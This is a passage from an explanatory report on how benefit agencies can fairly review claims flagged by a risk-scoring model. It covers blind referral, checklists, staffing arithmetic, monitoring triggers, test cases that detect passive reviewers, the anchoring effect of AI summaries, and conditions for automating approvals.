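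A control case reveals missed fraud only if the official recognises the fraud. If she accepts a forged payslip, the agency will count the request as correct, so a second official should check some control cases more thoroughly. DWP's assessment doesn't compare blind referral with open referral, and the argument for blind referral rests mostly on experiments about anchoring in other kinds of work.

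### Telling the official what to check

The opposing argument is that a reviewer who doesn't know what looked wrong may search the whole file for any fault, as Dutch officials did in the childcare benefits scandal. She may also miss the one discrepancy that mattered. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), two people reviewed the same 60 video adverts with the AI's findings hidden, and agreed on the faults little more often than they would have by chance. Two people watching adverts is weak evidence about benefit claims, but the result fits the worry that reviewers without guidance look for different things.

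Better evidence comes from the Los Angeles court system. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for checking requests for default judgment, which a court can grant to a debt collector when the debtor doesn't respond to the lawsuit. The tool uses a language model to suggest whether a case meets each legal requirement, and links each suggestion to the relevant lines in the court file.

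The researchers trained 66 law students and gave each of them 12 cases, with or without the tool. Students with the tool judged the requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and worked about 26% faster. The tool helped most when students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact. For example, students with the tool made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt.

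The students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some they would probably have avoided without it. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while evidence they could check made them less likely to. An agency should therefore show the official which fact is in doubt and where to find it, without the score or an argument for refusal. For example, it could tell her that the claimant reported wages of £600 for July and the employer reported £900, which she can check, unlike a "high risk" label.

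Control cases need similar prompts, or officials will recognise these cases by the lack of prompts. The simplest solution is the same short checklist for every case, covering facts such as wages, rent and who lives in the home. The students without the tool also had a checklist, and they rejected more defective cases than the court had. The checklist may partly explain this, though the students also had more time. Officials may stop looking for anything a checklist leaves out, so it should end by asking whether anything else seems unusual.

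### Recording a first view

An agency can also hide the discrepancy until the official has made an initial decision. She goes through the checklist, records whether she would approve or refuse the claim, and names her main evidence. The software then shows her the discrepancy, and she records a final decision with a reason for any change.

This order lets the agency measure how much the software influences her. If she sees the flag first and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether she would have reached the same conclusion alone. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment in which workers classified images with an AI's help, used the same order for this reason.

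The software can still influence people who record their own view first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final answer. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, so someone who began at 40% and saw 60% would end at about 50%. Moving halfway is sensible if the software is about as accurate as the expert. But the pathologists relied on it more under time pressure, even though time pressure doesn't make the software more accurate.

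Officials who intend to approve a claim should see the discrepancy, and officials who intend to refuse it should see the evidence in the claimant's favour. Showing the discrepancy to the first group and nothing to the second would save time, but it would be unfair because any change of mind would be towards refusal. If the extra step takes five minutes of a 30-minute review, an agency that is short of staff could limit it to all planned refusals and a random sample of the rest.

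### How many cases can staff review?

An agency should decide how long a fair review takes, then set the threshold for selecting cases so that reviewers have that much time for each one. For example, 20 reviewers who each have six productive hours a day have 7,200 minutes a day in total.

| Referrals per day | Minutes per case |
|---|---|
| 240 | 30 |
| 480 | 15 |
| 1,200 | 6 |

An official can do little more than open and skim a file in six minutes. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend even less time, about four minutes, on each request for default judgment. They have to verify over a dozen requirements, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each.

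Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the debt collector should have corrected first. The audit can't prove that haste caused these mistakes, but the average file is about 55 pages long, and the researchers' assistants needed 14 minutes to check one.

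If the agency allows 30 minutes per case and includes 24 control cases a day, it can review the 216 highest-scoring claims. It should also allow time for a second review when the claimant sends documents. If one case in three needs another 30 minutes, the average review takes 40 minutes and the team can handle only 180 cases a day.

Now suppose the model flags 1,200 claims a day. If the agency refers them all and staff keep to 30 minutes each, the backlog will grow by 960 cases a day. After one five-day week it will contain 4,800 cases, or 20 days' work. Reviewing every flagged claim properly would take 100 officials. An agency that can't hire another 80 should process the 960 claims a day it can't review as if the model had not flagged them. It will then pay some wrong claims, but managers can at least see that cost and decide whether to hire more staff. Cutting reviews to six minutes each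 to cover all 1,200 claims would hide the cost.

### From referral to decision

Suppose the official finds that the claimant reported £600 for July and the employer reported £900. The review could continue like this:

1. She checks the agency's own records for an explanation, such as a payment that the employer reported in the wrong month.
2. If that doesn't settle it, she tells the claimant which figure is in doubt and what evidence would help. The claimant has at least a month to reply and can do so by phone.
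3. The agency keeps paying in the meantime, except for brief holds when it suspects a false identity.
4. The official approves the claim or writes a finding that explains which evidence supports a refusal or a lower award. She can't use the score as evidence.
5. If the claimant appeals, someone who has not worked on the case examines the evidence before reading the first official's conclusion.

Agencies don't always check their own records. According to the National Audit Office, DWP overpaid an estimated £62m in 2025-26 because it failed to take account of people's income from other benefits, even though those benefits are in its own records. DWP classes some of these cases as claimant error, and the auditors have objected to this since 2018-19.

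If officials refuse 28% of 240 cases, as the careful reviewers did in the worked example, and each written finding takes ten minutes, the team spends about 11 hours a day on findings, or 9% of its time. Requiring a finding for each refusal also makes approval the easier choice, so some officials may let doubtful claims through to avoid the paperwork. That is still better than requiring a supervisor's permission to clear a flagged case but not to refuse it. The agency can check a random sample of approvals to see how many doubtful claims get through.

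Officials also need training. DWP's public record for the advances model lists the required training as "N/A". This may just mean that staff don't need training on a model they can't see, but they still need to learn how to judge evidence such as a foreign payslip.

Finally, nobody should have a target for refusals. An agency-wide target for reducing overpayments can also encourage refusals. DWP wants to reduce overpayments across the welfare system to 2.8% of spending by 2028-29, and a wrongful refusal can't raise that figure because the agency hasn't paid anything. Managers under pressure to meet the target could therefore tolerate too many wrongful refusals. Publishing an estimate of wrongful refusals next to the overpayment rate would make them harder to ignore.

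### What to monitor, and when to stop

An agency needs to monitor the model, the officials and the people waiting for an answer. The triggers in this table are only examples, and the right numbers depend on the benefit.

| Measure | What it tells the agency | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate compared with random controls | Whether the score finds more errors than chance | Retrain if the lift stays below 2 for three months |
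| Agreement rate, together with test cases | Whether officials check the flags | Require a second official for refusals if staff refuse over 10% of correct test cases |
| Refusals reversed on appeal or by a second reviewer | How often people wrongly lose money | Stop new referrals if over 5% of sampled refusals are wrong |
| Delay for people with correct claims | What the checks cost honest people | Cut referrals if the slowest tenth wait over two weeks for a first payment |
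| Referral and hit rates by group | Whether selection is unequal without good reason | Retrain if a group's referral rate is over 1.25 times the average but its hit rate is no higher |

The agency should decide which results would trigger action before it sees them. DWP has given no number for the drop in performance or the disparity that would make it retrain its model. It decided that the disparities it found in 2024 raised no immediate concerns. That decision would have been easier to trust if DWP had said beforehand how large a disparity would concern it.

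Triggers must also allow for chance. Suppose officials find errors in 27% of 500 flagged claims and 3% of 500 randomly chosen claims. The lift is 9, but with samples this size the true value could easily be anywhere from 5 to 15. An agency that reacted to one bad week would keep shutting down a good model. But an agency shouldn't wait three months if it discovers a broken data feed or hundreds of wrongful refusals.

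Because many people never appeal, a second official should also review a random sample of refusals without knowing the first official's decision. If the results are bad enough to stop the model, the random reviews should continue, to show whether errors increase without it. Someone whose performance doesn't depend on the model's savings should have the power to stop it.

### What does 98% agreement prove?

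If an agency reports that its officials agree with 98% of the model's flags, the model may be working, or the officials may be refusing almost every claim they receive. The table compares the two possibilities for 1,000 flagged claims. In both cases, the agency also slips in 50 test claims that it knows are correct.

| | Accurate model, careful officials | Poor model, passive officials |
|---|---|---|
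| Flagged claims that are wrong | 980 | 270 |
| Flagged claims refused | 980 | 980 |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% |
| Correct flagged claims refused | Almost none | At least 710 |
| Correct test claims refused, out of 50 | 2 or 3 | 49 |

The agreement rate is identical, but the test claims show the difference. Officials' views before they saw the flag would also help. If they intended to refuse 950 of the claims, they mostly reached the same conclusion as the model independently. If they intended to refuse only 300, the flag changed their minds about most of the others.

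The Los Angeles court showed perfect agreement in a sample of 92 requests for default judgment. It rejected none on the requirements that Worledge and colleagues examined, yet six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The staff were agreeing with debt collectors rather than with a model, but the danger is similar. Only 6% of people sued for debt in that court respond, so usually nobody is there to point out a mistake.

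The best test cases are old claims that the agency investigated thoroughly, with the names and dates changed. An agency can also use live control cases, but their true outcome is less certain, and someone has to make sure that a mistaken refusal never reaches the claimant. The test should include wrong claims as well as correct ones, because otherwise an official could pass it by approving everything.

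Fifty test cases take 25 hours to review, about a fifth of one day's work for the team of 20. Fifty cases are enough to detect passive reviewing across a team, but not to judge one person, who might see only two or three of them. Staff should know that the agency uses test cases, but not which cases are tests.

### When AI also writes the case summary

Blind referral is of little use if the official starts with an AI-written summary that says the claimant "failed to declare wages". The summary can anchor her as strongly as a score. It can also leave out a letter that explains the discrepancy, which she may then never open.

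The order in which people read things seems to matter a great deal. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries of product reviews along with some of the reviews. The researchers had edited the summaries to contradict the reviews half the time. On a five-point scale, a summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points if they read it before the reviews and 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence either way. People often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them, so asking officials whether a summary influenced them is probably not a good test.

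Choosing a dog leash is very different from deciding a benefit claim, and trained officials may be more careful. But when a file is short, reading the main documents first is a precaution that takes little time. For long files, software could highlight the relevant passages instead of writing a summary. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting cut the time a task took by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

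If an agency does use summaries, it should make every statement easy to check. The Los Angeles tool extracts quotations, confirms that they appear in the court file, and then writes its explanation from them. This prevents invented quotations, but not omissions. The tool retrieves only four or ten pages of the file for each question, so the explanation will leave out the decisive page if it isn't among them. The researchers say this rarely happened in the 20 cases they used to develop the tool.

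A software-written summary of a case file should list the evidence in the claimant's favour and name any documents the software couldn't read. The software shouldn't have access to the risk score, which may bias the wording against the claimant. The agency can test officials by leaving an important payslip out of the summary of an old case and checking whether they find it in the file.

It can test the software for bias in a similar way. Worledge and colleagues changed the debtors' names in 155 cases to suggest different races and genders, and the tool's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. This is reassuring, but the test covered only names, and a benefit file contains many other clues to a person's background.

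### When could an agency automate approvals?

If random audits show with enough confidence that few low-scoring claims are wrong, an agency could justify approving some of them automatically. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends this lighter kind of supervision for financial fraud detection, with people monitoring the system and stepping in when needed.

The worked example needed about 2,100 audits to show with 95% confidence that no more than 2% of automatic approvals were wrong. That assumes the agency chose one threshold in advance. If it tries ten thresholds and picks the best, it has ten chances of being misled by luck, so Deng's method divides the permitted 5% risk of a mistake among them. This raises the number to about 3,700 audits for each threshold's group of claims. The audits for different thresholds can overlap, but even 3,700 would occupy the team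 of 20 for more than 15 days. Spreading the audits out leaves more time for other reviews but delays automation.

The agency also has to guess how quickly errors could increase after the audits. Suppose its audits are three months old on average and it assumes a rise of 0.1 percentage points a month. If the true rise is 0.3 points a month, the guarantee weakens from 2% to 2.6%. Since nobody can know the rate in advance, the agency should assume a fast one and keep auditing after automation begins.

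The agency needs a limit on the amount of money at risk as well as on the share of wrong approvals, because the second doesn't limit the money lost. If 2% of approvals are wrong and average £5,000, while the rest average £500, the wrong ones account for 17% of the money. The agency should probably also send large claims to an official, whatever their score.

Deng's method returns claims to manual review as soon as the audits no longer support automation. This could be difficult for a benefit agency, because 20 officials who together review 240 cases a day would need 389 working days to get through the 93,350 low-scoring claims in the example. The agency could more realistically lower the threshold in stages, so that officials take back the riskiest claims first, and keep enough trained staff to review them. A claimant who gave accurate information shouldn't face a penalty if the software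 approved her claim by mistake.
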